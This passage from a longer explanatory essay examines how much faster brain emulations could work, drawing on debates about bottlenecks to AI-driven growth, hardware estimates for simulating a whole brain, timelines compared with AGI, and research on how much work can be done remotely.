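Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejects both the idea that powerful AI would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), imagines millions of AI systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners and work at 10 to 100 times human speed. He warns that the physical world, or the software they use, might hold them back, and he repeated both the speed and the warning in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Economists ask how much one more unit of labour adds when something else is scarce.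 An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei wants people to ask the same about intelligence, and he lists five things that could run short or get in the way:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells and animals can't hurry, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
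- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People set limits through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. A drug company can't skip a clinical trial because it already feels sure of the answer.
- Physical laws are absolute. No message travels faster than light, however urgent it is.

Extra thinking time does little to improve forecasts of chaotic systems, because small errors in them grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, making the starting error a thousand times smaller offsets about ten doublings, which extends the useful forecast by only about 20 days. An emulation that spent a subjective year on the forecast could not improve it much without better measurements.

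Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen with time, because intelligence can be used to find ways around them. Scientists might learn to do in a dish what now requires a live animal, or design a faster kind of clinical trial. His best evidence is the history of CRISPR, a gene-editing method based on part of the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known about this part since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that a lack of good ideas often delays such discoveries, and that more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. The example is slightly weaker than he suggests, because biologists did not demonstrate what CRISPR does for bacteria until 2007, so part of the delay came from the kind of slow experiment that Kelly has in mind.

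Readers have criticized Amodei's position from both sides. In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen thinks that human failings, institutions and laws will slow progress more than Amodei expects. In an online discussion of the essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks. This doubt is reasonable for clinical trials and paperwork, which people designed and could redesign, but less so for the speed of light.

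### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, however quickly its abilities improve. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they divide the process into four stages and find speed limits at every one. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and finally organizations and laws change to suit them.

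AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but they took more than two decades because mistakes on a real road can kill people. Much of the knowledge in an organization is also unwritten, so an AI has to learn it on the job and may have to learn it again at the next company.

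Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power did little to raise productivity. Factory owners who adopted it saved little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and then changed how they hired, trained and managed their workers.

Emulations would avoid some of this. An emulated accountant would arrive already trained and could pick up a company's unwritten habits as any new recruit does, so a company could hire one without redesigning anything. But to benefit from the accountant's speed, the company would have to change a lot. If it kept its monthly budget meeting, it would be like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old layout.

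In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI tends to speed up steps that were not the bottleneck, because earlier software has already made those steps quick. Regulation and other outside constraints often keep the slow steps from speeding up. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that in law and some other competitive fields, higher productivity may only make both sides work harder. Two emulated lawyers could exchange a thousand pages of argument in a morning, but a human judge would still have to read them.

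Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas, because few tasks need fast reactions or long, rapid calculations. They accept that chess and running a nuclear reactor do, but in a reactor a narrow automatic tool can do the fast part. This argument is weaker when applied to emulations, because fast reactions are a small part of what a speed-up of 1,000 offers. It also allows a year of skilled thought in less than nine hours, which would be valuable to anyone designing an aircraft or preparing for a trial. Narayanan and Kapoor are more persuasive about tasks that people already do nearly as well as anyone could. They include election forecasting among these, and if they are right, an extra year of thought would barely improve a forecast.

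The economy has so far behaved much as they predicted. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) noted in May that, three and a half years after the launch of ChatGPT, economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and radiologists' employment and pay were still rising. In a World Bank talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan recalled that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. The profession has kept growing, and Narayanan says this does not seem to be because radiologists have a known ability that AI lacks.

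This evidence doesn't show how much of the delay comes from the outside world and how much from AI that isn't yet good enough. Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that AI still can't do any whole job from 2022 without supervision. A successful emulation of a radiologist could, by definition, do all of a radiologist's desk work, so AI's limited ability would not delay it, but hospital rules and patients' habits still would.

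### One report, step by step

In a hypothetical example of how these delays add up, a company asks a consultant whether to open a second warehouse. The consultant needs the company's sales data, interviews with two managers and a director's approval of the finished report. The hours below are office hours, eight to a day, and the example assumes that the company's staff take the same time whether the consultant is a person or an emulation.

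| Step | Person | Emulation at 10 times human speed | Emulation at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the work and ask for the data | 4 hours | 24 minutes | 14 seconds |
| Wait for the data | 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Analyse the data | 20 hours | 2 hours | 72 seconds |
| Wait until the two managers are free | 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Interview them | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
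| Write the report | 16 hours | 1 hour 36 minutes | 58 seconds |
| Wait for the director to read and approve it | 6 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| **Total** | **64 hours** | **28 hours** | **24 hours 2 minutes** |

A person would need eight working days. An emulation at 10 times human speed would need three and a half, and one at 1,000 times would need three days and a couple of minutes. The first tenfold speedup saves the client 36 working hours, but the next hundredfold speedup saves less than four more and would cost far more in hardware.

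The consultant could save eight hours by booking the interviews at the same time as asking for the data, so that the two eight-hour waits overlap. A person would then take 56 hours, and the fastest emulation would take two days, making it about three and a half times as fast. The emulation would have another small advantage, because it could analyse the data in just over a minute when they arrived and go into the interviews knowing what to ask. A person would have to put off the interviews for 20 hours or start them unprepared.

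After that, the consultant can't do much. Two copies could interview the managers at the same time and save an hour. The emulation could also spend several subjective months making the report more thorough, but a longer report might take the director longer to read.

### What a connected emulation can do while it waits

Gwern suspects that people who dismiss fast emulations are picturing them locked in the chamber. An emulation on the internet can ask a question and get an answer. At 365 times human speed, the answer will seem slow to arrive, but that is better than waiting up to a year for the door to open. An emulation can also use the same electricity grid and chip factories as everyone else, so it doesn't need to bring its own food, doctor and power station. Many more minds could therefore run at high speed than could live in the chamber, and they could keep each other company.

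Emulations would not age physically either, so the dozen doctorates become more attractive, but the loss of mental flexibility that Hanson describes would still limit a very long career.

Gwern's most useful suggestion for ordinary work is that an emulation can switch to another task while it waits. Sandberg reaches a similar conclusion by weighing the time it takes to try several tasks against the benefit of finding a good one. A person with an eight-hour day can't try ten jobs for an hour each, but an emulation at 1,000 times human speed has 8,000 subjective hours in that day, so it could try all ten and spend nearly the whole day on the best. This makes sense only if switching takes little time or effort and the emulation can soon tell which jobs are worth doing.

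The fast consultant could therefore take on many clients at once, working for others while it waits for one client's data and approvals. But it has to attend the interviews, which run at the managers' speed. Each report takes a person 42 hours of attention and the emulation a little over two, nearly all spent listening. The emulation's output is therefore about 21 times a person's, far short of 1,000 times.

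Copies running at different speeds would remove this limit. One emulation at 1,000 times human speed could do the planning, analysis and writing for 25 reports an hour, while fifty copies at human speed held the interviews. If running costs are proportional to speed, all fifty would cost a twentieth as much as the fast one. Apart from the time needed to pass on notes, the group would do the work of about 1,050 people if 200 new clients came every working day. Gwern also suggests that an emulation with nothing to do could slow itself down to human speed. An hour's wait would then feel like an hour, and the owner would save most of its running cost.

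As with the lawyer's contracts, switching tasks can restore nearly all of the emulation's advantage in total output, but it doesn't get any single report done sooner. The emulation can shorten a client's wait only by removing a slow step or persuading someone to do it faster.

Gwern argues that businesses would have a growing reason to remove the slow steps. When a person works with software that keeps getting faster, the person's share of the total time approaches 100 per cent, and replacing the person becomes the only way to speed the work up much further. Sandberg notes that engineers already try to send fewer requests to slow parts of a system. In the warehouse example, an emulated director at 1,000 times human speed could read and approve the report in 22 seconds. If the managers and the staff who send the data were also emulations at that speed, the whole job would take less than four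 minutes.

Companies may not want this, because a director's approval also makes someone responsible for the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of overseeing AI, and a company that kept a human director for that purpose would keep the six-hour wait. A company without one would still need months to build the warehouse.

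## How fast an emulation could run on real computers

Most of the examples so far assumed an emulation running at least ten times faster than a brain, and often 1,000 times or more. Estimates of how fast an emulation could run differ by a factor of about a million. The high estimates compare one transistor with one nerve cell, and show what might be possible on ideal hardware. An emulation of a whole brain on today's chips would run at a few times human speed at best, and the best-known simulation of that size ran at less than a hundredth of human speed.

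### Comparing a transistor with a nerve cell

A nerve cell usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react. Hanson notes in *Scales* that the fastest electronic circuits switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second, which is more than 10 billion times faster. He supposes that a computer would need 10,000 of these switching cycles to work out whether a simulated cell should fire, because quite complex programs can run in that many cycles if they do much of their work in parallel. Dividing 10 billion by 10,000 gives a speed-up of a million.

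Signals between cells would speed up by at least as much. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second. Signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, which is one million to 300 million times faster.

These figures depend on exceptional hardware. An ordinary processor runs at about 3 billion cycles per second, so 10,000 cycles take about 3 microseconds. Hanson's method then gives a speed-up of about 6,000. In comparing signals, Hanson also assumes that an emulation is no bigger than a brain. A signal in the fastest nerve fibres crosses a brain in a little over a millisecond. An electronic signal crosses a computer hall 100 metres wide in about two-thirds of a microsecond, which is only about 1,900 times faster.

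Yudkowsky and Soares make a more cautious comparison in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another online supplement to their book. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest nerve cells fire only about a hundred times a second. Even if doing the work of one firing took 1,000 transistor operations in a row, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. They add that the 1,000 is not a prediction of how many operations a full simulation of a nerve cell would take. They are estimating how fast human-style thinking could run in principle, so the 10,000 figure applies better to an AI designed for speed than to a copy of a brain.

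Both calculations count only the operations that must run one after another. All other operations run at the same time, so each of the brain's 86 billion nerve cells needs its own circuits. Neither calculation includes a price for this hardware.

### Simulating a whole brain step by step

A nerve cell's voltage changes continuously, but a computer can calculate it only at separate moments. A spike, the electrical pulse of a firing cell, lasts about a millisecond. If the moments are too far apart, the model gets the shape and timing of the spikes wrong. In *Constructive community race* (2025), a review of efforts to speed up brain simulations, Senk, Kurth and colleagues say that models of this kind need an update at least every 0.1 milliseconds, so one second of brain time takes at least 10,000 steps.

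The steps have to run in order, because what a cell does next depends on which other cells have just fired. Many chips share the work, so they have to exchange data about spikes and stay synchronized. If one chip is late, the others have to wait.

Memory determines how many chips the machine needs. A human brain has roughly 170 trillion synapses, and storing the state and connections of each takes about 16 bytes, for a total of 2.7 petabytes (2.7 million gigabytes). An H100, a chip that many AI companies use, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the synapses alone would fill 34,000 of them. An emulation that can learn needs more data for each synapse. Storing numbers less precisely would save some space, and leaving out the weakest connections might save more, although nobody has shown that a brain model would still work properly without them. These adjustments put the total between 1 and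 3.5 petabytes, or roughly 10,000 to 40,000 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, renting 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour.

Each of those 20,000 chips would simulate about 4.3 million cells. Zanichelli and colleagues use a moderately detailed model cell, divided into five compartments, that needs about 345 arithmetic operations per step. Each chip would therefore do about 1.5 billion operations per step. An H100 can do about 130 trillion of these operations a second, so the cell calculations for each step would take about 11 microseconds.

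A step covers 100 microseconds of brain time. To run at N times human speed, the machine has to finish each step in 100/N microseconds.

| Speed relative to a person | Clock time for each step | Time left after computing the cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 microseconds | 89 microseconds |
| 5 | 20 microseconds | 9 microseconds |
| 10 | 10 microseconds | none |
| 100 | 1 microsecond | none |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 microseconds | none (light travels 3 centimetres in this time) |

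Running an emulation at about 5 times human speed looks feasible, because computing the cells leaves 9 microseconds of each time step for the synapses and for messages between chips. At 10 times human speed, computing the cells alone would take longer than the time step, so that speed does not look feasible.

Even running at 5 times human speed depends on a shortcut called event-driven simulation, in which the computer updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. A typical cell fires perhaps once a second, so this avoids nearly all of the 10,000 updates per second that each synapse would otherwise need. Without the shortcut, the machine would have to read 2.7 petabytes at every step. Twenty thousand H100s can together read about 60 petabytes a second, so simulating one second of brain activity would take more than seven minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect event-driven methods to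 cut the computing by a few orders of magnitude, but they warn that the saving could shrink in large, densely connected networks where many cells fire.

Schons, who led the work on their report, also estimates that a human brain would need about 20,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the family of chips that includes the H100) and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the operation count above comes from the same project and Schons's figure is for the simplest kind of model cell. Zanichelli and colleagues are also more cautious about speed, concluding that real-time emulation of a human brain may be feasible in the not-too-distant future, at first on large clusters of chips. They call hardware requirements "radically uncertain" because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs. The 2008 roadmap's estimates ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations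 per second.

The calculation above also assumes that the chips work at full speed, but brain simulations run far below it. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 86 billion cells on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. The simulation sustained 24 quadrillion operations per second, about 1 per cent of the processors' combined peak of about 2,200 quadrillion. If an emulation ran at the same fraction of peak speed, the 11 microseconds would become about 1,000, and it would think at a tenth of human speed. Simulations with more detailed cells might use the chips better, because they do more arithmetic for each number fetched from memory.

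A buyer who wanted more speed could add chips. With 40,000 of them, computing the cells would take less than 6 microseconds, and 10 times human speed might be possible. The machine would cost twice as much per hour but run the emulation twice as fast, so a subjective hour would still cost $8,000. Hanson expects cost to stay proportional to speed up to a million times human speed, but on a cluster like this it would not. Feng and colleagues measured a delay of 1.07 microseconds for a message crossing one link in LineShine's network, which is longer than the 1 microsecond that a whole step lasts at 100 times human speed.

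Careful programming can hide some of this delay, because signals also take time to travel through a real brain. In Feng and colleagues' model, the average spike is due about 76 steps after the cell fires, so the software sends many spikes before they are due, while the processors keep computing. But some connections have a delay of only one step, and the cells they join would need to be on the same chip or very close together.

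At $8,000 for each subjective hour, an emulation would cost about 40 times as much as a professional who charges $200 an hour, or 200 times as much if it ran only at human speed. The warehouse report from the previous section would take a person 64 office hours, an emulation at 5 times human speed 32, and an emulation at 1,000 times human speed 24. The slower emulation would therefore save most of the time that the faster one would. But its computing for the report would cost nearly $1.3 million unless it had other work to do while it waited or its owner could rent out the chips.

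### How fast brain simulations have run

In the best-known simulation at human scale, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion cells in 2024, using about 14,000 GPUs. It ran at 1/120 of real time, a speed at which the roughly five minutes of brain time it covered would take ten hours. Schons attributes the slowness mainly to communication between the GPUs, which spent much of their time waiting for each other's messages.

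*Digital Twin Brain* (2023), an earlier paper from the Fudan team, lists some older large simulations. The table compares two of them with the 2024 run and with several runs of a much smaller network, which represents the cells under about one square millimetre of the brain's surface. The times for the small network come from Senk and colleagues.

| Simulation | Model cells | Clock time for one second of brain time |
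|---|---|---|
| Rat-scale brain | 58 million | 65 seconds |
| Network on Japan's K computer | 1.86 billion | 41 minutes |
| Fudan University, 2024 | 86 billion | 2 minutes |
| Small network on a computer cluster, 2018 | about 100,000 | 2.5 seconds |
| Small network on SpiNNaker, 2019 | about 100,000 | 1 second |
| Small network on one gaming GPU, 2023 | about 100,000 | 0.27 seconds |
| Small network on neuroAIx, 2023 | about 100,000 | 0.05 seconds |

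The small network became a standard test because researchers could compare very different machines on it. In 2014, simulating one second of its activity took several minutes. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) reports that SpiNNaker, a computer designed for simulating nerve cells, was the first to run it in real time. The fastest machine in the table, neuroAIx, runs it 20 times faster than real time, using 35 boards with chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange for a particular job. Senk and colleagues point out that ordinary computers running current software need longer just to send the messages than neuroAIx needs for the whole simulation.

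The human-scale simulations did not emulate any particular person. The Fudan team estimated the wiring from a scan of one researcher's brain at a resolution a million times too coarse to show single cells. They also gave each cell about 600 synapses, which Schons estimates is a tenth to a fifth of the real number. Feng and colleagues' newer simulation has 100 trillion synapses, about twice as many as the Fudan model. Their abstract reports operations per second and efficiency, but not speed relative to a real brain.

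Feng and colleagues save memory by recalculating synapses from a formula whenever the program needs them. This works if the detailed wiring is invented. A particular accountant's memories and skills presumably depend on the specific connections in that accountant's brain, which no short formula could reproduce. Programmers can take similar shortcuts with the small test network. Senk and colleagues report that replacing its individual connection strengths with averages leaves the usual measures of its activity unchanged. An emulation that has to store a real person's connections and change them as it learns may therefore be unable to match some of the fastest results.

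Simulations with more biological detail are smaller. In 2025 researchers used 145,728 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse's whole cortex, the outer layer of its brain, with 26 billion synapses and 9 million neurons modeled in detail. A human brain has about ten thousand times as many neurons.

Emulation has come closest to success with the fruit fly, because researchers have mapped its wiring. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a model of 139,255 fly nerve cells and about 50 million synapses controlling a simulated body. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the simulated fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae, but it cannot form memories because its connections never change. A map of a male fly's nervous system, with 166,700 cells, followed in September.

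An emulated accountant that, like the fly model, couldn't form lasting memories would be nearly useless at any speed. It might answer a question sensibly but would not remember the client's name the next day. The models that Zanichelli and colleagues used to estimate hardware needs also leave out the long-term changes that form memories.

A lack of data has held back emulation more than a lack of speed. Schons notes that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model cells, far more than the roughly 300 nerve cells of the worm *C. elegans*. Researchers published the worm's wiring in 1986, yet nobody has fully emulated the worm. The best recordings capture only about half of its nerve cells at once, and only for a few minutes, so modellers still can't set all the numbers in their equations correctly.

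### Ways to run an emulation faster

Hardware built specially for emulations might run them faster than the low estimates suggest. The neuroAIx cluster beat ordinary chips on a small network, but at its ratio of 35 boards per 100,000 cells, simulating a brain's 86 billion cells would take about 30 million boards. Messages between distant boards would also take longer than messages within the small cluster. Intel's Hala Point, a much larger special-purpose system, has more than 1.15 billion model cells and 128 billion synapses, which is a little over 1 per cent of a human brain's cells and less than 0.1 per cent of its synapses.

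Energy also limits how fast an emulation could run. Senk and colleagues report that neuroAIx uses 0.048 millionths of a joule each time a spike reaches a synapse. If each of a brain's 170 trillion synapses received one spike per second, the same technology would use about 8 megawatts at human speed, compared with about 20 watts for a brain. At a million times human speed, the emulation would need about 8 terawatts, more than twice as much electricity as the world generates. Hanson's estimate therefore depends heavily on its condition that energy and cooling be cheap enough. Computers as efficient as a brain could run the emulation at a million times human speed on 20 megawatts, but they would have to be about 400,000 times more efficient than neuroAIx. NeuroAIx, from 2023, is only about 10 times more efficient than the best 2018 machine in Senk and colleagues' review.

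Waiting for faster ordinary chips would help less than their advertised speeds suggest. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak computing speed has grown about threefold, the rate at which chips can read memory 1.6-fold, and the capacity of the links between chips 1.4-fold. If these trends continued for ten years, computing would become about 240 times faster, memory 10 times faster and the links only 5 times faster.

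Simpler model cells would make a bigger difference. The simplest cells in common use add up incoming signals, slowly leak charge, and fire when the total passes a threshold. They need perhaps 30 operations per step, so the 11 microseconds of computing would fall to about 1. Ten times human speed would then be realistic on 20,000 chips, and 20 or 30 times might be. *Understanding Computational Costs of Cellular-Level Brain Tissue Simulations Through Analytical Performance Models* calculates that, if memory were the only limit, one processor could simulate about 10,000 of the simplest cells faster than real time, but only about 1,000 of an intermediate kind. It would barely keep up with a single cell of the most detailed kind.

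The simplification could remove something the person needs. A nerve cell's branches can do some processing of their own, and hormones and other chemicals change how whole groups of cells respond. Zanichelli and colleagues say that researchers still have to find out by experiment which of these details matter. Researchers could compare a simplified emulation of a fly with a real fly, but if a simplified emulation of a lawyer lost some professional judgement, the loss might not show up for months.

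A more radical idea is to distil the emulation by training an ordinary AI network to imitate it. AI companies already use this method to make small models that behave much like large ones. Some researchers estimate that a brain's useful work takes only about 10¹⁵ operations per second, a ten-thousandth of the 10¹⁹ that Schons gives for a simulation. A distilled mind that came close to the lower figure might run on a handful of chips. It could also be far faster than the original, since AI models already write much faster than people.

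But the full emulation would have to run first, to produce examples for the network to learn from. Imitating a few seconds of behaviour at a time might be fairly cheap. Learning how someone's plans and opinions develop over a year could require a subjective year of examples, which would cost about $70 million at $8,000 an hour and take ten weeks at 5 times human speed. The result would no longer be an emulation by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, because it would match the person's behaviour without copying the process that produces it. Like the language model trained on a diary, it might invent an answer when asked about something outside its training. That may be acceptable for routine work, but it is hard to see why a customer would pay for the emulation for such work rather than use an existing AI model.

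### Whether emulations or human-level AI will come first

Human-level AI will very probably arrive before a human emulation. Schons thinks an accurate emulation of a fly or a young fish could arrive within three to eight years. A mouse might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years.

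The field is also tiny, with fewer than 500 people in the world working directly on brain emulation, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate. The European Union's Human Brain Project, an earlier attempt to move faster, set out to simulate a whole human brain, but that effort soon failed, according to *Simulating the whole brain as an alternative way to achieve AGI*, an article by the leader of the Fudan project. One of the project's most successful results was a much coarser model, with one set of equations for each brain region, which doctors have tested in treating epilepsy. The article still presents whole-brain simulation as another route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas.

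Few experts expect brain emulations to arrive before AGI. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters for *Futures with Digital Minds*, asking how likely it was that the first digital minds would exist before AGI, which they defined as AI that matches or outperforms people at almost all economically valuable tasks. The median answer was 27.5 per cent. Several respondents mentioned how long brain emulation would take, and one argument was that emulations could come first only if countries agreed to halt work on AGI.

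The chance of a human emulation arriving before AGI should be lower than 27.5 per cent, because the survey counted any computer system with subjective experience as a digital mind. The respondents thought brain simulations were the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience, but they expected the first digital minds to be AI systems based on machine learning. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably included too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. The survey also predates the rapid advances in AI of 2026, which make emulations even less likely to arrive before AGI.

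Advanced AI could make emulation possible sooner by designing better experiments and automatically tracing nerve cells through brain images. But people or robots would still have to process a physical brain. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that 20 of the fastest electron microscopes would need about four years to image a mouse brain. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so imaging one in a year would take about 190,000 of these microscopes. Newer methods that use ordinary light may need far fewer. Still, Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process as much as the digital parts, because chemistry and physics limit how fast the laboratory work can go.

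The first human emulation will therefore probably not run on today's chips. If the capacity of the links between chips kept growing 1.4-fold every two years, it would be about 40 times greater by 2048. A machine limited only by that capacity could then run an emulation at about 200 times human speed instead of 5. The real gain would probably be smaller, because adding capacity is easier than shortening delays. Running at 1,000 times human speed or more would probably still need special hardware or a much simpler model of the brain.

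By then, anyone who wanted fast digital work could probably get it from an AI for much less money. The most likely customers for an emulation would be those who needed a particular person, such as a company that wanted its retired founder's advice.

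## How much work can be done through an internet connection

If computers became cheap enough for companies to hire emulations for ordinary jobs, an emulation without a body could do only remote work, meaning work that needs only a computer and an internet connection. About a third of the tasks in US jobs are of this kind, and Americans already spend about a quarter of their working days at home, but far fewer jobs consist entirely of such tasks. If remote labour became almost unlimited, the economy would grow to an estimated one and a half to more than ten times its present size. The estimates differ mainly because economists disagree about how well remote work can replace work on site.

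### Jobs that people could do from home

The economists Dingel and Neiman made the best-known estimate in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020). They used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that includes surveys of workers in nearly 1,000 occupations, and chose 15 conditions, any one of which would rule out working from home. For example, they excluded an occupation if most of its workers were outdoors every day, the average worker used email less than once a month, or operating vehicles or equipment was very important to the job. They then counted the people in the remaining occupations.

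By this method, people could do 37 per cent of US jobs entirely from home. These jobs pay more than average and account for 46 per cent of all wages. *Who and how many can work from home?* used a different method for Norway, in which people recruited online judged descriptions of each occupation's tasks. It estimated that 38 per cent of Norwegian jobs could be done from home in 2019, with a range of 24 to 51 per cent.

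Dingel and Neiman call their figure an upper bound because their rules account for what makes working from home impossible but miss much of what only makes it difficult. The rules also fit people better than emulations. They class childcare workers and photographers as able to work from home, but both jobs require a body. They wrongly exclude travel agents and telephone operators. When Dingel and Neiman rated occupations by their own judgement, they corrected all four classifications and found slightly fewer jobs that people could do from home.

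The estimate of 37 per cent also shows only how many jobs an emulation might be able to do, and is little guide to how many it could do faster than a person. Under the rules, 98 per cent of America's 8.8 million teachers count as able to work from home. An emulated teacher could give an online lesson, but only as fast as the class could follow it. Leaving out teachers lowers the estimate by about six percentage points, to 31 per cent. Managers, another large group in the 37 per cent, spend much of their time talking to people.

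### Remote tasks in mixed jobs

Most jobs combine tasks that need only a computer with tasks that need someone to be physically present. Matthew Barnett, writing in 2025 for the research group Epoch AI, therefore looked at tasks instead of whole jobs. He had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, label every task in O*NET as remote or not, and checked a small random sample by hand. The model labelled 34 per cent of tasks as remote. But only about 13 per cent of occupations had their five most important tasks all labelled remote, and 18 per cent had their top three all labelled remote.

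If remote tasks were scattered at random, fewer than one occupation in 200 would have all five tasks remote, since 0.34 to the fifth power is 0.0045. Remote tasks are therefore heavily concentrated in certain occupations, such as programming. The other remote tasks are spread among jobs that an emulation could do only in part. A company could give those tasks to an emulation, but would first have to separate them from the job and pay someone else to do the rest.

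Barnett suggests that he counted far fewer fully remote occupations than Dingel and Neiman because they asked what people could do at home in an emergency. During the pandemic, customers accepted remote versions of services they would normally want in person. Barnett asked which tasks software could soon take over, a question more relevant to an emulation.

The table gives some typical occupations. The percentages are Dingel and Neiman's estimates for each occupation's broad group, and the last two columns are illustrative.

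| Occupation | Jobs in the group that people could do from home | What a connected emulation could do | What someone else would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer | 100% | Nearly everything | Replace broken hardware |
| Accountant | 88% | Accounts, tax returns, most client meetings | Count the stock in a warehouse |
| Lawyer | 97% | Research, drafting, negotiation by email | Appear in a courtroom |
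| Civil engineer | 61% | Designs and calculations | Inspect the site |
| Biologist | 54% | Analysis and writing | Run the experiments |
| Nurse | 5% | Records and some advice by phone | Nearly all of the care |
| Cook | 0% | Menus and orders | Cook |
| Builder | 0% | Estimates and schedules | Build |

Some highly educated work can't be done remotely. In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), the AI researcher Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu divide the economy into "intelligence" work, which people can do virtually, and physical work. They put surgery, classroom teaching and courtroom advocacy in the physical group because these require someone to be in the room. Some jobs that could be done remotely require a licence or proof of identity, which none of these counts takes into account.

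### How much remote work employers offer

Many more jobs could be done remotely than employers advertise as remote. In *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space* (2026), the economist Stephen Hansen, Lambert and colleagues examined nearly 600 million online job adverts from five English-speaking countries. Three people read each of 10,000 short passages and judged whether it offered at least one day of remote work a week. The researchers trained a small language model on these judgements and used it to classify every advert. Its labels were correct for 98 per cent of the passages held back from training.

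By mid-2026, about 9 to 10 per cent of US job adverts offered at least one remote day a week, up from about 3.5 per cent in 2019. In Britain, the share rose from about 2 per cent to nearly 17 per cent. These figures adjust for differences in the kinds of jobs on offer, so Britain's higher share is not simply due to having more office jobs.

Remote work is more common in practice than in adverts. Hansen and colleagues estimate that people spent a quarter of full US workdays in 2025 at home or elsewhere off site. Their figure comes from a monthly online survey. *SWAA September 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives the survey's latest results. Americans worked about 26 per cent of their paid days from home in July 2026. Over the past year, 12 per cent of full-time employees were fully remote, 26 per cent split their week between home and the workplace, and 62 per cent were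 always on site. The survey may include too many people who are comfortable with technology, so the true share of remote days could be a little lower.

These studies could each classify the same accountant's work differently. Dingel and Neiman would count the whole job as remote, because none of their conditions rules it out. Barnett would count the tax returns but not the visit to the warehouse. Hansen and colleagues would not count the job as remote if the advert did not mention remote work, even if the accountant later worked from home every Friday. Barrero and colleagues would count those Fridays as one remote day in five.

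Employers may leave remote work out of an advert because they would rather negotiate it later, or because applicants already expect it. Adverts also cover only new jobs, while the survey covers everyone in work. The figure of 9 or 10 per cent is therefore probably too low for an emulation looking for a job. But it is too high in one way, because it includes jobs with four days a week in the office.

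Whether a job can be done remotely is a poor guide to whether employers offer remote work. Hansen and colleagues found that in occupations Dingel and Neiman classify as suitable for home working, an average of 16 per cent of US job adverts in 2025 offered any remote work, with shares ranging from almost none to 59 per cent. In the unsuitable occupations, the average was 4 per cent, but one reached 38 per cent. About a third of adverts for travel agents offered remote work, although Dingel and Neiman's rules class the job as impossible to do from home. Kindergarten teaching is classed as possible to do from home, yet it had one of the lowest shares of any occupation. Many kindergarten teachers had taught by video during the pandemic, but schools stopped this as soon as they could.

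The share of job adverts offering remote work varies more between companies than between occupations. In 2022, the aerospace companies Lockheed Martin and Boeing each offered remote work in about half of their adverts for managers. By 2025, Lockheed Martin offered it in nearly all of them and Boeing in about 10 per cent. The managers' work presumably changed little in those three years, so the difference probably reflects what each company wanted.

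Employers would have different reasons for accepting or refusing an emulation than for letting a person work from home. A company that wants its staff to meet in the office might not want a colleague who exists only on a screen, but it might accept one that could do a month's analysis overnight. What people could do from home is therefore probably a better guide to the work emulations would eventually do, while what they do from home now is probably a better guide to the jobs emulations would get first.

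Emulations would also face competition from AI for remote jobs. UCLA Anderson Review's *Your Remote Job May Help AI Replace You* describes a study by Gregor Schubert, who found that after ChatGPT's release, remote job adverts fell by about 19 per cent at companies with many jobs that AI could easily affect.

### What unlimited remote labour would add to output

A company with plenty of remote labour might still be short of people on site. This matters less if employers can easily replace on-site work with remote work, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If remote work becomes 1 per cent cheaper compared with on-site work, employers will use about σ per cent more of it for each hour of on-site work. If σ is zero, they need the two in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

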